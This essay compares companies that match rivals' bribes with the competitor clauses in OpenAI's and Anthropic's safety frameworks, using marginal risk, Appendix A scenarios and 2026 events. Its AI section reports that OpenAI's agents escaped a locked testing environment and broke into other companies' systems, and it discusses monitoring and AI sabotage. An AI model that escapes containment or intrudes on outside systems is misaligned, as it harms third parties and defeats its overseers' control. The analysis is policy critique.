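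The philosopher Joseph Heath's market failures approach to business ethics explains why equality among the bidders is not enough. Competition allows companies to do things that would be unkind elsewhere, such as taking a rival's customers and putting its staff out of work. Heath thinks society permits this because, under the right conditions, competition gives buyers better products at lower prices. Companies may therefore win in ways that serve this purpose, mainly through lower prices and higher quality, but not by exploiting market failures, for example by deceiving customers who cannot check a product or leaving others to bear the harm from pollution.

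The permission doesn't cover bribes, because a bribe wins the contract without making the equipment better or cheaper. A rival's bribe is also not covered, but that doesn't extend the permission to the company's bribe, since adding a second bribe doesn't help the hospitals.

One objection is that Heath's reasoning suits markets that work reasonably well, and that a company need not follow the rules of competition in the ministry's market, which has already failed. A stronger version is that the state is at fault, because it asks companies to compete honestly but doesn't protect them from those that don't. I think this gives the company a good claim against the state for protection, or even for compensation, but no claim on the patients, who did not choose a corrupt minister to put the company at a disadvantage.

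Nichols (2021), a professor of business ethics at the Wharton School, goes further and derives a duty from the market failure itself. He writes about the arms trade, which he thinks could not operate without the market failures that let bribery flourish. Since arms companies benefit from those failures, he argues, they owe a duty to the people whom bribery would harm. The argument applies only partly to hospital equipment. The company may also earn more because there is one large buyer and outsiders find it hard to compare complicated machines, and those features make the bribe easier to hide. But there are many private hospitals and foreign buyers, so its business depends less on market failure than the arms trade does.

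### When the company would close

Now suppose the company employs 400 people and will close without this contract. Lockheed made a similar claim, but the case here is stronger because closure is otherwise certain and one contract would prevent it.

Survival carries more weight than profit. Thomas Hobbes, whom Green cites, held that a person need not act on the laws of nature when nobody else does and obeying them "procures his own certain ruin". Green adds that a manager with responsibilities to others in the firm may sometimes be required, not just permitted, to take part in a bad practice that protects them. Losing a job usually harms a worker far more than a lower dividend harms a shareholder with many investments.

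But Hobbes was writing about people, who die when they are ruined. A company that closes can sell its designs and its factory, and if its equipment is the best, someone will probably want to make it. Its workers suffer, some of them badly, but most find other work. If the company wins, it saves 400 jobs and perhaps costs a rival a similar number, so employment may be no higher in the country that bought the equipment or in the world as a whole.

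A company that needs a bribe to survive this year because it cannot earn enough honestly will probably need another next year, and would have to rely on the survival argument again. That would not apply to a company facing one temporary crisis, such as a bank refusing to extend a loan before a new product goes on sale. Even then, the owners would have to explain why the hospitals' patients, rather than the company's lenders or shareholders, should bear the risk.

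Survival works better as an excuse than as a justification, because the payment harms the same people however desperate the payer is. It also excuses individuals better than companies. A sales representative who pays because she will lose her job and her visa if she comes home without the contract deserves much less blame than the director who set her target.

### How the company knows

So far we have assumed the company knows for certain that all three rivals paid. A real company hears this from someone, often an agent who earns a commission if the company wins. *Multinational Corporations, Governance Deficits, and Corruption* warns that frequent corruption doesn't mean every deal is corrupt or that no officials are honest.

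Suppose 30 percent of bidders in a market bribe, and each decides independently. An honest company facing three rivals will meet at least one briber in about 66 percent of its tenders, but all three will be bribing in fewer than 3 percent. The company might lose to bribes repeatedly and sincerely conclude that everyone pays, even though 70 percent of bidders do not.

Even in a very corrupt market, where each rival has an 80 percent chance of bribing, all three will have paid only about half the time. If the agent always reports that all three have paid when it is true, and also does so half the time when it is false, his report raises the probability from 51 to about 68 percent. If he says it to every client about every tender, his report does not change the probability at all. Rivals do not decide independently, since they hear the same rumours and may copy one another, so the true figures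 could be higher or lower. But an agent with a commission at stake can substantially change a company's beliefs without knowing whether its rivals have paid.

The company will lose if even one rival has paid, and in the very corrupt market at least one will have paid in more than 99 percent of tenders. The claim that an honest bidder will lose is therefore often easier to support than the claim that everyone is paying bribes. Companies usually make the second claim, perhaps because it sounds more like a defence.

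False reports can also cause the bribery they describe. If each of four agents tells his client that the other three have paid, all four companies may bribe the minister even though each would have preferred an honest tender. None of the companies has lied, and each can later cite the others' bribes as proof that it was right.

### Paying for a contract already won

In *Must bribery always be unethical?*, Griffiths and Crisp defend some payments, though in rather different circumstances. Crisp is a moral philosopher at Oxford. Griffiths worked for many years in management consulting, and the paper describes four incidents in Latin America in which he was the partner in charge.

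In the first incident, a government minister phoned the firm on a Saturday afternoon, four days before a deadline, and told it not to submit a proposal to a state pension administration. He said it would get no more government work if it did. State-owned companies provided over 95 percent of the firm's revenue. The partners decided he was bluffing, submitted the proposal and lost.

The other three incidents involved money. A manager at a multinational's local subsidiary told the firm it could have a contract for a $50,000 "fee", for which another company would issue a legal invoice. A state-owned bank wanted 3 percent of a contract for an election campaign. After a firm had spent many unpaid hours helping a local government plan a recycling centre, the mayor and the planning director asked for equal contributions to their two parties.

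Griffiths and Crisp think these three demands differ from ordinary bribery. The official asked for the payment, the firm had already produced the best proposal, and paying would only release a contract it had earned. If the firm refused, between ten and twenty consultants could lose their jobs and the public could lose a useful service. Griffiths and Crisp claim that consequences count for something in any plausible moral theory, and can sometimes be good enough to justify a payment that would normally be wrong. They do not endorse judging every act by its consequences alone.

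The argument would fit the hospital case only if the facts were different. Suppose independent doctors have tested all four machines, the ministry has announced that the company won, and the minister refuses to sign until he receives $2 million. The company then has a much better claim to the contract, and the payment looks more like an extortion payment than a bribe. But the company would be paying because the minister is blocking the contract, and it would have the same reason to pay if every other bidder were honest. So even if Griffiths and Crisp are right, they have not defended matching a rival's bribe.

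Griffiths and Crisp's own cases also fit the argument less well than they suggest. In the $50,000 case, the partner thought one other bidder might still be in the contest, so it was not certain that his firm had won. In the recycling case, the firm had helped the council prepare the project, with an unwritten understanding that it would be well placed in the tender. The firm may have deserved both contracts, but the evidence is mostly the winning side's opinion of its own proposal. Griffiths and Crisp acknowledge the risk of bias, and say that Crisp's detachment and the passage of at least ten years reduce it.

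They also conclude that payments like these do not harm the community, because the official gains only at the supplier's expense. That is doubtful in the bank's case, because the firm could cover the money from a margin it had built into the price, and without that margin it could have charged the bank less. In two of the cases the money was for politicians' election campaigns, so opponents who were not collecting from contractors would have been at a disadvantage. Griffiths and Crisp mention this harm but leave it out of their conclusion.

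Their paper also contains the best argument against relying on its conclusion. They note that nearly every philosopher who judges acts by their consequences would tell business people not to judge that way when asked for a bribe, because self-interest and self-deceit would distort the answer. Such philosophers would want a company where nobody even considers paying. The two positions are consistent, since an act can be right even if nobody who could perform it can be trusted to recognise that it is right. But a manager looking for guidance should follow the warning against weighing the consequences, even if paying is right in exceptional cases.

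In the bank case, the partner refused to contribute because his firm would have dismissed anyone caught in this kind of conduct. He did not ask whether the joint-venture partner paid the whole amount, and he was glad when the contract arrived. The strict rule kept his firm's money out of the campaign, but he had a good reason not to find out whether the bribe went ahead without him.

### Which claims call for a common rule

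Most of the hospital company's arguments support a common rule better than they support a bribe. The company says it will lose if it alone refuses to pay, but a rule enforced on all four bidders would remove that disadvantage. It says the contest is unfair, and the rule would make it fair without charging the hospitals for it. It also says that one refusal changes nothing, but a common rule would produce four refusals at once and leave the minister with nobody to sell to. And if the company's equipment is the best, an honest tender is the most likely way for the hospitals to get it.

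A company that can win contracts honestly is safer under a common rule against bribery, but one that has poor equipment and survives by paying bribes may close because of the rule. The second company's fear of closing is real, and it gives the company a reason to want the bribery to continue. Whether a company would support enforcement that cost it some of its own contracts is therefore a good test of which kind it is.

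The company may reply that it would welcome such a rule, but that the minister is deciding on Friday. Nader described this attitude as "doing what everyone is doing wrong until everyone stops doing it". The company can consistently want a rule while acting as if it did not exist, just as people can campaign for higher taxes without sending the government extra money. But people who pay only the tax they owe wrong nobody, whereas the company would be corrupting an official at the hospitals' expense while it waited.

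Paying would also make the rule harder to get. Rivals could cite the company as one more example that everybody pays, and the company would stand to lose a contract if investigators looked at the tender. It now has evidence from inside the contest, which prosecutors seldom get, that three bidders paid a minister. It can take this evidence to the authorities in the rivals' home countries, or join the other suppliers that refuse to pay, as shipping companies have done at some ports. Once it has paid the minister $2 million, it can hardly report the others without reporting itself.

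## OpenAI and Anthropic: safety commitments that depend on rivals

AI developers also worry about losing ground to less careful rivals. Testing a model for dangerous abilities delays its release, and safeguards take staff and computing power that could go toward the next model. The monitoring that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, introduced in August 2026 has a computing overhead of about 20 percent, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, have both published safety rules that depend partly on what their competitors do.

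### What a safety framework is

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which safeguards its most capable models require. It consists mostly of promises that if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company will have certain protections in place before releasing it or, in extreme cases, before developing it further.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It deals only with severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model has "High" capability in biology, for example, if it could give meaningful help to someone with basic technical training who wants to create a known biological threat. OpenAI must then protect the model against theft and have robust safeguards against misuse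 before releasing it. A model has "Critical" capability if it would create a new kind of threat, such as by helping an expert design a highly dangerous new pathogen. OpenAI must then have safeguards during development too.

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. Some governments now require large developers to publish one. But each developer still writes its own, largely decides for itself whether it has complied, and can change the text.

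A competitor clause makes a developer's own standard depend on what rivals do. It is usually justified by marginal risk, the risk that one developer's model adds to the risk others' models already create. Suppose a rival's badly protected model creates a 5 percent chance of a catastrophic attack each year. A second company's model would add 0.1 percentage points with full safeguards and 0.5 with weaker ones. Weakening the safeguards makes the second company's contribution five times as large, though it adds only 0.4 points to the existing 5 percent risk. If five companies all reason this way, together they add 2 points, though each can truthfully call its own share small.

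### OpenAI's four conditions

OpenAI added its competitor clause in April 2025. The clause applies if another developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI reasons that this could raise the risk to the world so much that its own safeguards would achieve less, and it may then "adjust" the safeguards it requires for that kind of capability. The announcement, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), lists four things the company would do first:

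1. Rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed.
2. Publicly acknowledge that it is making an adjustment.
3. Assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. Keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

Requiring confirmation rules out acting on rumours about rivals. It is also hard to satisfy, because while anyone can test whether a released model refuses misuse, outsiders can't easily check how well a company protects its models from thieves or what it allows its own staff to do with them.

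OpenAI has promised to acknowledge publicly any use of the clause, so it should not be able to use it secretly. The promise does not cover how much detail the company would give, or whether the announcement would come early enough for anyone to object.

The condition on overall risk matters most, and its strictness depends on the word "meaningfully". If OpenAI read the word strictly, it could remove only safeguards that had become useless, for instance because attackers could already get identical help elsewhere. A looser reading would allow the extra 0.4 points in the example above. OpenAI sets no numerical threshold and makes the assessment itself. The test also covers only one company's adjustment at a time, so several developers could each pass it while the total risk rose substantially.

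OpenAI promises to stay more protective than the rival "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety", and to share information that supports its claim. This sets a minimum, but it could be a low one. If safeguards were scored out of 100, with OpenAI's at 90 and a careless rival's at 40, OpenAI could drop to 41 and still be more protective. Other developers with the same clause could follow, so one careless company could pull them all down nearly to its own level, unless the condition on overall risk prevented it.

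Rivals also affect OpenAI's decisions when it doesn't invoke the clause. The company's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, recommends whether the safeguards for each release are sufficient. It must consider, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning dangerous models that other companies have released and any public evidence of how well those companies safeguard them. OpenAI attaches none of the four conditions to this step. If the committee thought rivals had already made the world riskier, it could accept somewhat weaker safeguards for a new model without OpenAI announcing an adjustment.

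Both companies let competitors influence what they do about a dangerous model, but not whether they classify it as dangerous. OpenAI measures how much a model would help someone make a bioweapon compared with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's later release cannot make the same ability count as harmless. For the most advanced chemical and biological threats, Anthropic similarly compares its models with a world that has only the best AI of 2023.

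### Has OpenAI used the clause?

OpenAI does not appear to have used it. The best opportunity came in August 2026, when tests of an unreleased model called Astra suggested that it might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended computer systems without human help. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability. It tightened security, began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, and paused internal Astra work that did not yet meet the stricter requirements. The announcement does not mention competitors' safeguards.

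Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards, both concerning its own technology. One was its model Astra, and the other was an incident in which its AI had exploited systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated Astra as the company's first model with Critical capability.

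Under the framework, OpenAI was to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August the company paused only part of the work, though it had not yet concluded that Astra was Critical. Outsiders would have trouble judging whether this followed the rule, because OpenAI had put off specifying the safeguards for that level. But it responded to a dangerous model by adding protections, and it did not cite less careful rivals as a reason to do less.

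The clause may not last in its present form. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document on its legal obligations and described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). Constantin reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework. When OpenAI rated Astra in September, it still linked to the April 2025 version.

A company can also weaken its framework by rewriting it, whatever its competitors do. In the first version of its framework, OpenAI tracked the risk of extremely persuasive models and set the Critical threshold at content strong enough to make almost anyone act on a belief against their interests. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the 2025 version, saying that it did not fit the new definition of severe harm and needed responses from society as a whole. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted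 that society had to respond but thought this did not let OpenAI "off the hook".

Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, raised a more general problem in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. He thought the new version was better organised and welcomed its attention to the dangers of models that OpenAI uses internally. But the framework did not specify how sure the company had to be that its safeguards worked, so he concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment". If he is right, OpenAI may seldom need the competitor clause, because the ordinary rules already leave it so much discretion.

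### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before a major rewrite, as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would have to pause if its models became dangerous faster than its safeguards improved.

Anthropic's original 2023 policy already allowed it to loosen its restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Few companies could have claimed that an ordinary competitor fitted this description.

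The October 2024 version put a much broader exception in a footnote to the rules on changing the policy. The footnote, which Stein-Perlman quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, applied if another frontier developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own requirements, because the risk it added would be small. If it did, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government for regulation.

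OpenAI's clause appeared six months after this footnote and follows the same reasoning. OpenAI notes in its framework that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's policy, but it does not say this of the competitor clause, so the resemblance may be a coincidence or may reflect a shared worry.

Other developers also took rivals into account. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind described some safeguards as recommendations for the industry as a whole, and warned that whether it adopted them might depend on whether others did. Meta's framework of the same month included a test of whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. That test takes account of rivals less directly, since a model may not uniquely enable something that other tools already make possible.

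### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, went much further than an exception. Anthropic now lists what it plans to do itself "regardless of what any other company does" separately from its more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

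Anthropic presents this as the answer to a collective action problem, in which the result depends on what every developer does. If one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The world could end up less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic adds, however, that "this situation has not yet arisen", and that it considers the situation likely enough to prepare for.

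Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave Time magazine much the same reason when the new version came out. He said it did not make sense for the company to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic (2026) gave a longer explanation in its announcement, beginning with what had worked. The policy had led the company to build better safeguards, including automated filters that block requests related to chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had adopted these safeguards alone and at reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version, and some companies had installed similar filters.

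It then described three difficulties. First, Anthropic had expected its thresholds to provide clear warnings that would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not establish that the risk was high. Second, governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness. Third, a company acting alone might be unable to achieve the safeguards for the most capable models. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that protecting a model from the world's best-equipped government hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

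I think these reasons support the change less evenly than the announcement suggests. Stopping the best government hackers would be just as impossible if Anthropic had no competitors. Under the old policy, a company that could not build the required safeguards was supposed to stop, so the promise would have mattered precisely when the company could not meet the standard. To explain why it should carry on instead, Anthropic has to argue separately that pausing alone would leave the field to less careful developers. The case for dropping the promise therefore depends heavily on what competitors would do, and by Anthropic's own account they had not yet put it in that position.

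A footnote in Anthropic's previous policy would already have let the company respond if rivals did not cooperate. Anthropic now says that policy required acceptable risk "without regard to" what other developers did, which overlooks the footnote. Version 3.0 also lets the company plan on the assumption that rivals will not cooperate. Anthropic replies that it wanted to change the rules openly before reaching the highest thresholds, and that the alternative was to define the missing safeguards so loosely that it could easily comply. Changing the rules in advance does seem better than finding a convenient interpretation once a model is ready.

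### The three scenarios in Appendix A

Anthropic still has some promises to delay its models, but it made them depend on competitors. These promises are in an appendix on "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff or that come with a doubling of the pace of AI progress.

| Scenario | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| **Anthropic is in the lead.** It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. |
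| **Competitors have strong safety measures.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it can. |
| **A competitor has a better safeguard.** It has strong evidence of a significant improvement that it could adopt at similar or lower cost. | Make a significant effort to match or exceed it, but not necessarily delay anything. |

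The table leaves out the situation that worries people most, in which a competitor with weak safeguards is ahead or close behind. Anthropic makes no commitment to delay in that case. The second scenario requires all competitors to have strong measures, so one careless competitor is enough to free Anthropic from that scenario's commitment to delay. If there are four competitors, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of being able to demonstrate good safeguards, all four will manage it only about 41 percent of the time.

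The commitment that applies when Anthropic leads also expires as its lead shrinks. If Anthropic were four months ahead but needed six months to make a model safe, the commitment could expire with two months of work left. Anthropic would then be bound only if every competitor catching up had strong safeguards of its own.

Uncertainty also frees Anthropic from the stricter standard, which binds it only if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead or strong evidence that its rivals are careful. Otherwise, it follows its own plan. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies, and says it will use its best judgement. OpenAI, by contrast, starts from its full standard and must confirm that a rival is careless before lowering it, so the standard stays in place when nobody knows how safe the rivals are, which is probably the usual case.

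| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, October 2024 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Full safeguards for each threshold | Full safeguards for each threshold | The company's own plan; stricter industry standards are recommendations |
| What changes it | A rival has a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic is clearly ahead, or all relevant rivals have strong safeguards |
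| Effect | OpenAI may lower its requirements | Anthropic might lower its requirements | Anthropic must delay if its own safeguards fall short |
| Limit or check | No meaningful increase in overall risk; safeguards stay above the rival's | Acknowledge the overall risk and argue for regulation | Board and trustees must approve if marginal risk plays a major role |

OpenAI may be less strict in practice than it looks in this comparison, because it decides what counts as sufficient and can consider rivals when making that decision. Anthropic has committed to fewer outcomes but has promised to explain more of its reasoning.

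In April 2026 Anthropic added a passage to the appendix of its February *Responsible Scaling Policy*, saying that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even when none of the scenarios applies. Anthropic (2026) described the addition as a clarification, because the company had always been free to pause. That freedom matters, but a company would have it even without a policy.

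### What Anthropic promises whatever its rivals do

Anthropic's own plans are close to its recommendations for the less advanced dangers. For models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, the company promises to maintain or improve its existing protections and expects to meet the industry standard continuously. It also expects to meet the standard for AI systems that might sabotage the organisations relying on them, though it doesn't guarantee this.

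The gap widens for AI that can automate research. Anthropic recommends that a developer at this level should be able to argue strongly that neither a team backed by a leading government nor the developer's own staff, including the chief executive, could misuse or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious research projects on security, keep central records of all critical AI development, and use AI to search those records for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans to become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them. These are substantial projects, but Anthropic promises only to do the work, not to reach the level of safety it recommends.

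Most of the other unconditional commitments concern disclosure and oversight. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers. It has promised to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. If it relies on that comparison to justify going ahead, it must describe how its competitors' models and safeguards compare with its own, and what it has done to encourage regulation.

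When marginal risk plays a major role in a decision, the report needs approval from the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate group of trustees that helps oversee the company. At least 200 employees receive the full report, and staff can report violations anonymously. If a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, an outside reviewer with no financial interest in Anthropic must examine the full version and publish an assessment.

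These rules make it harder to use competitors as a vague excuse, because somebody has to write the comparison down and defend it. The board and the trustees can still accept the comparison. The company also describes the targets in its safety roadmap as public goals, "not hard commitments", and says it will grade itself against them.

### Anthropic says it has reached the threshold

Appendix A became much less hypothetical in November 2026. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and its prospectus had warned that it might soon reach the threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes how Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it had reached the threshold. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had written that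 its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

The threshold is hard to apply because it concerns the pace of progress. In Anthropic's illustration, a normal year triples both computing power and efficiency, so models improve by a factor of 9. At double the pace, they would make two years of progress in one and improve by a factor of 81. The threshold also requires that AI doing research plausibly accounts for much of the increase in pace, and that the trend seems likely to speed up further. Anthropic revised this definition in April and July 2026.

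METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, saw Anthropic's confidential figures for the summer. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had publicly reported an acceleration factor below 2. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the confidential figures that the factor was 1.97, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then. In Anthropic's illustration, a factor of 1.97 would make models improve about 76-fold in a year, compared with 81-fold at a factor of 2. A commitment to delay could depend on differences of that size.

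Anthropic has declared the threshold met, but it is still unclear what the appendix requires. The company would have to decide whether it has clear evidence of a lead or strong evidence that all its competitors are careful. In the November filing, it told investors it was still "evaluating the implications". Version 3.4 of the policy, from July, was still current when Zinner wrote on November 12.

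Competition also makes the necessary evidence harder to obtain. Anthropic hopes developers will invest in demonstrations of safety that their rivals can understand, since its appendix works only if they do. But it withheld some of its own figures on the acceleration, saying they could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but if competitors do the same, each company will struggle to establish that the others deserve to be matched.

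### Critics and defenders

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was giving his own views, defended the rewrite in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected some people to be upset that the company was moving away from "hard commitments". But he wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop important commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. He thought it had been too easy to believe that the company could not back out.

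He is right about the text, as the exceptions of 2023 and 2024 show, but that doesn't mean little has changed. To use the old footnote, a company had to point to a particular competitor and admit it was lowering its standards. Employees, customers and journalists could then have asked whether the competitor was really so dangerous. Under the new policy, Anthropic can fall short of its recommendations without breaking a promise, although it must say so in its Risk Reports.

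GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, thinks that whether the rewrite does more good than harm will depend on how Anthropic carries out the changes and how other companies react. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it argues that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company will not follow in practice. GovAI values the new reports and roadmaps but notes that they still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to report about itself. It also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adopting the new forms of disclosure.

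The worry is reasonable because Anthropic's strategy assumes that companies imitate each other. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls this strategy the "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

Amodei writes that Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few recruits have done so, he says, other companies become much more interested in the practice. The early spread of safety frameworks, and OpenAI's adoption of reports that parallel Anthropic's, suggest that he is partly right. But competitors that copy a company's stricter rules may also copy its looser ones, and they would not need pressure from recruits to do it.

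Other critics object that Anthropic is itself one of the companies racing ahead. In November 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group chaired by the physicist Max Tegmark, condemned what it called Anthropic's reckless race towards AI that can build better versions of itself (Techkoll, *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen*, 2026). *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that more than 100 people protested outside the company's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in the preceding months, and some argued that it had pushed the whole industry closer to self-improving AI.

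This criticism challenges the premise of the rewrite. A company that is behind can plausibly say that its pause would change little, but a leading company helps set the pace that others feel obliged to match. Amodei thinks a leading company can do more to pull others towards better practices, but acknowledges that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, and that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He considers a complete halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

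On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how well a model follows its users' intentions and human values). The company could extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. It was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, on top of the dozens it had already moved. Nolan reports that Amodei called the decision proactive and said no incident had prompted it.

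The delay shows that Anthropic can still act alone after removing its implied promise to do so. Its shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened, so investors evidently did not expect a six-week delay to ruin it. However, one morning's trading is weak evidence, and a short, voluntary delay is a poor guide to how the company would behave if making a model safe took a year.

Amodei also proposed a legally required waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. In the meantime, Anthropic will try a 14-day waiting period.

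## What carries over from bribery to AI safety, and what does not

Amodei wants a law that requires every AI developer to observe a waiting period, and Anthropic will meanwhile try a shorter one by itself. American exporters were in a comparable position before the OECD Convention bound their rivals. Brewster and Dryden's *Building Multilateral Anticorruption Enforcement* draws analogies between anti-bribery law and international trade law, but I have found nobody who compares bribery with AI developers' safety policies, so the comparison here is my own.

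### A crime and a lawful choice

Bribing a foreign official usually breaks the law of the official's country, as the Justice Department's 1983 letter to Congress suggests, whereas an AI developer can usually weaken one of its safeguards legally. A developer that lowers a standard that was higher than the law required is more like a carmaker that stops fitting an optional safety feature than a company that bribes a minister.

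But foreign bribery was harmful long before Congress banned it. AI also changes faster than legislators usually act, so the absence of a law is weak evidence that a safeguard is unimportant. The legal difference may also shrink. GovAI notes that the companies' own frameworks became a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

AI developers have also made promises to the public, which Lockheed never did to Japanese taxpayers. According to GovAI, Anthropic's old commitment to pause contained an exception, but many people took it as binding and the company did not correct them. Anyone who joined Anthropic because of that impression has a complaint that does not depend on the law.

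AI developers have been much more open than the companies that paid bribes. A Marubeni executive signed a receipt for "peanuts", and managers at Siemens approved payments on removable notes. OpenAI and Anthropic published their competitor clauses before using them, and both promised some public explanation if they rely on them. Critics can therefore object to the exceptions in advance, which they could not do with secret bribes.

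### Who bears the harm

A bribe for a hospital contract harms patients who had no part in the competition. Likewise, a weak AI safeguard can harm people who never used the developer's product or agreed to the risk. Saving money on safeguards that protect outsiders looks much like polluting, which Heath's account of business ethics rules out as a way to compete.

Unlike Lockheed's executives, who did not depend on honest government in Japan, AI developers live in the world they may damage. But their own safety gives them little reason for care when an attack would kill only a small share of the world's population. Suppose a weaker safeguard adds 0.4 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people chosen at random from the world's eight billion. That adds 40 expected deaths a year, but only 0.000025 among the staff of a company with 5,000 employees. The developers'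 own safety matters much more for a catastrophe that would kill nearly everyone.

Delaying a model's release can also harm outsiders. Lockheed's bribes did nothing to improve its aircraft, but a more capable model may help researchers find a treatment sooner. Such benefits justify some risk, but it is hard to say how much, and the developer is a poor judge because it earns money from the release.

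### What a company can learn about its rivals

Lockheed's chairman had only gossip and a newspaper article to show that his competitors were paying bribes. An AI developer can open an account with a competitor and test whether the competitor's released model refuses dangerous requests. The developer can therefore have far better evidence than most bribers had. OpenAI requires such confirmation before it lowers its own standard.

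The evidence is much thinner for models that companies have not released. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and broken into at least two other companies' systems, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). By August the reported victims were Hugging Face and four unnamed services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). To judge how well OpenAI contained its models, competitors had to rely largely on what OpenAI and the victims told them.

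Still, a developer can prove its good conduct more easily than an exporter can, because it can let an auditor watch how it trains and tests its models, while an exporter cannot show that none of its consultants has paid an official anywhere. Auditors helped expose Lockheed's bribes in 1975 by refusing to certify its accounts. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has told leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. If the audits are thorough, they could provide some of the evidence about competitors that Anthropic's conditional commitments require.

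### Matching downwards and upwards

Competition can drive bribes up until they use up most of the profit, and it can drive AI developers' safeguards down towards those of the least careful company. In both cases, a company that matches its rivals makes it easier for the next one to justify doing the same.

Developers can also copy each other's better safety practices. GovAI counts 11 companies that adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first in 2023. It also welcomes Anthropic's promise to try to match a competitor's better safeguard if the cost is similar. Siemens could have followed General Electric in the same way after two board members learned about General Electric's compliance staff, but the bribery continued.

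But copying a document is easier than copying a safeguard, so the spread of safety frameworks is only moderate evidence that the safeguards themselves spread. Other companies may also copy Anthropic's retreat from its commitment to pause, though so far the retreat affects only future models, because Anthropic kept its existing protections.

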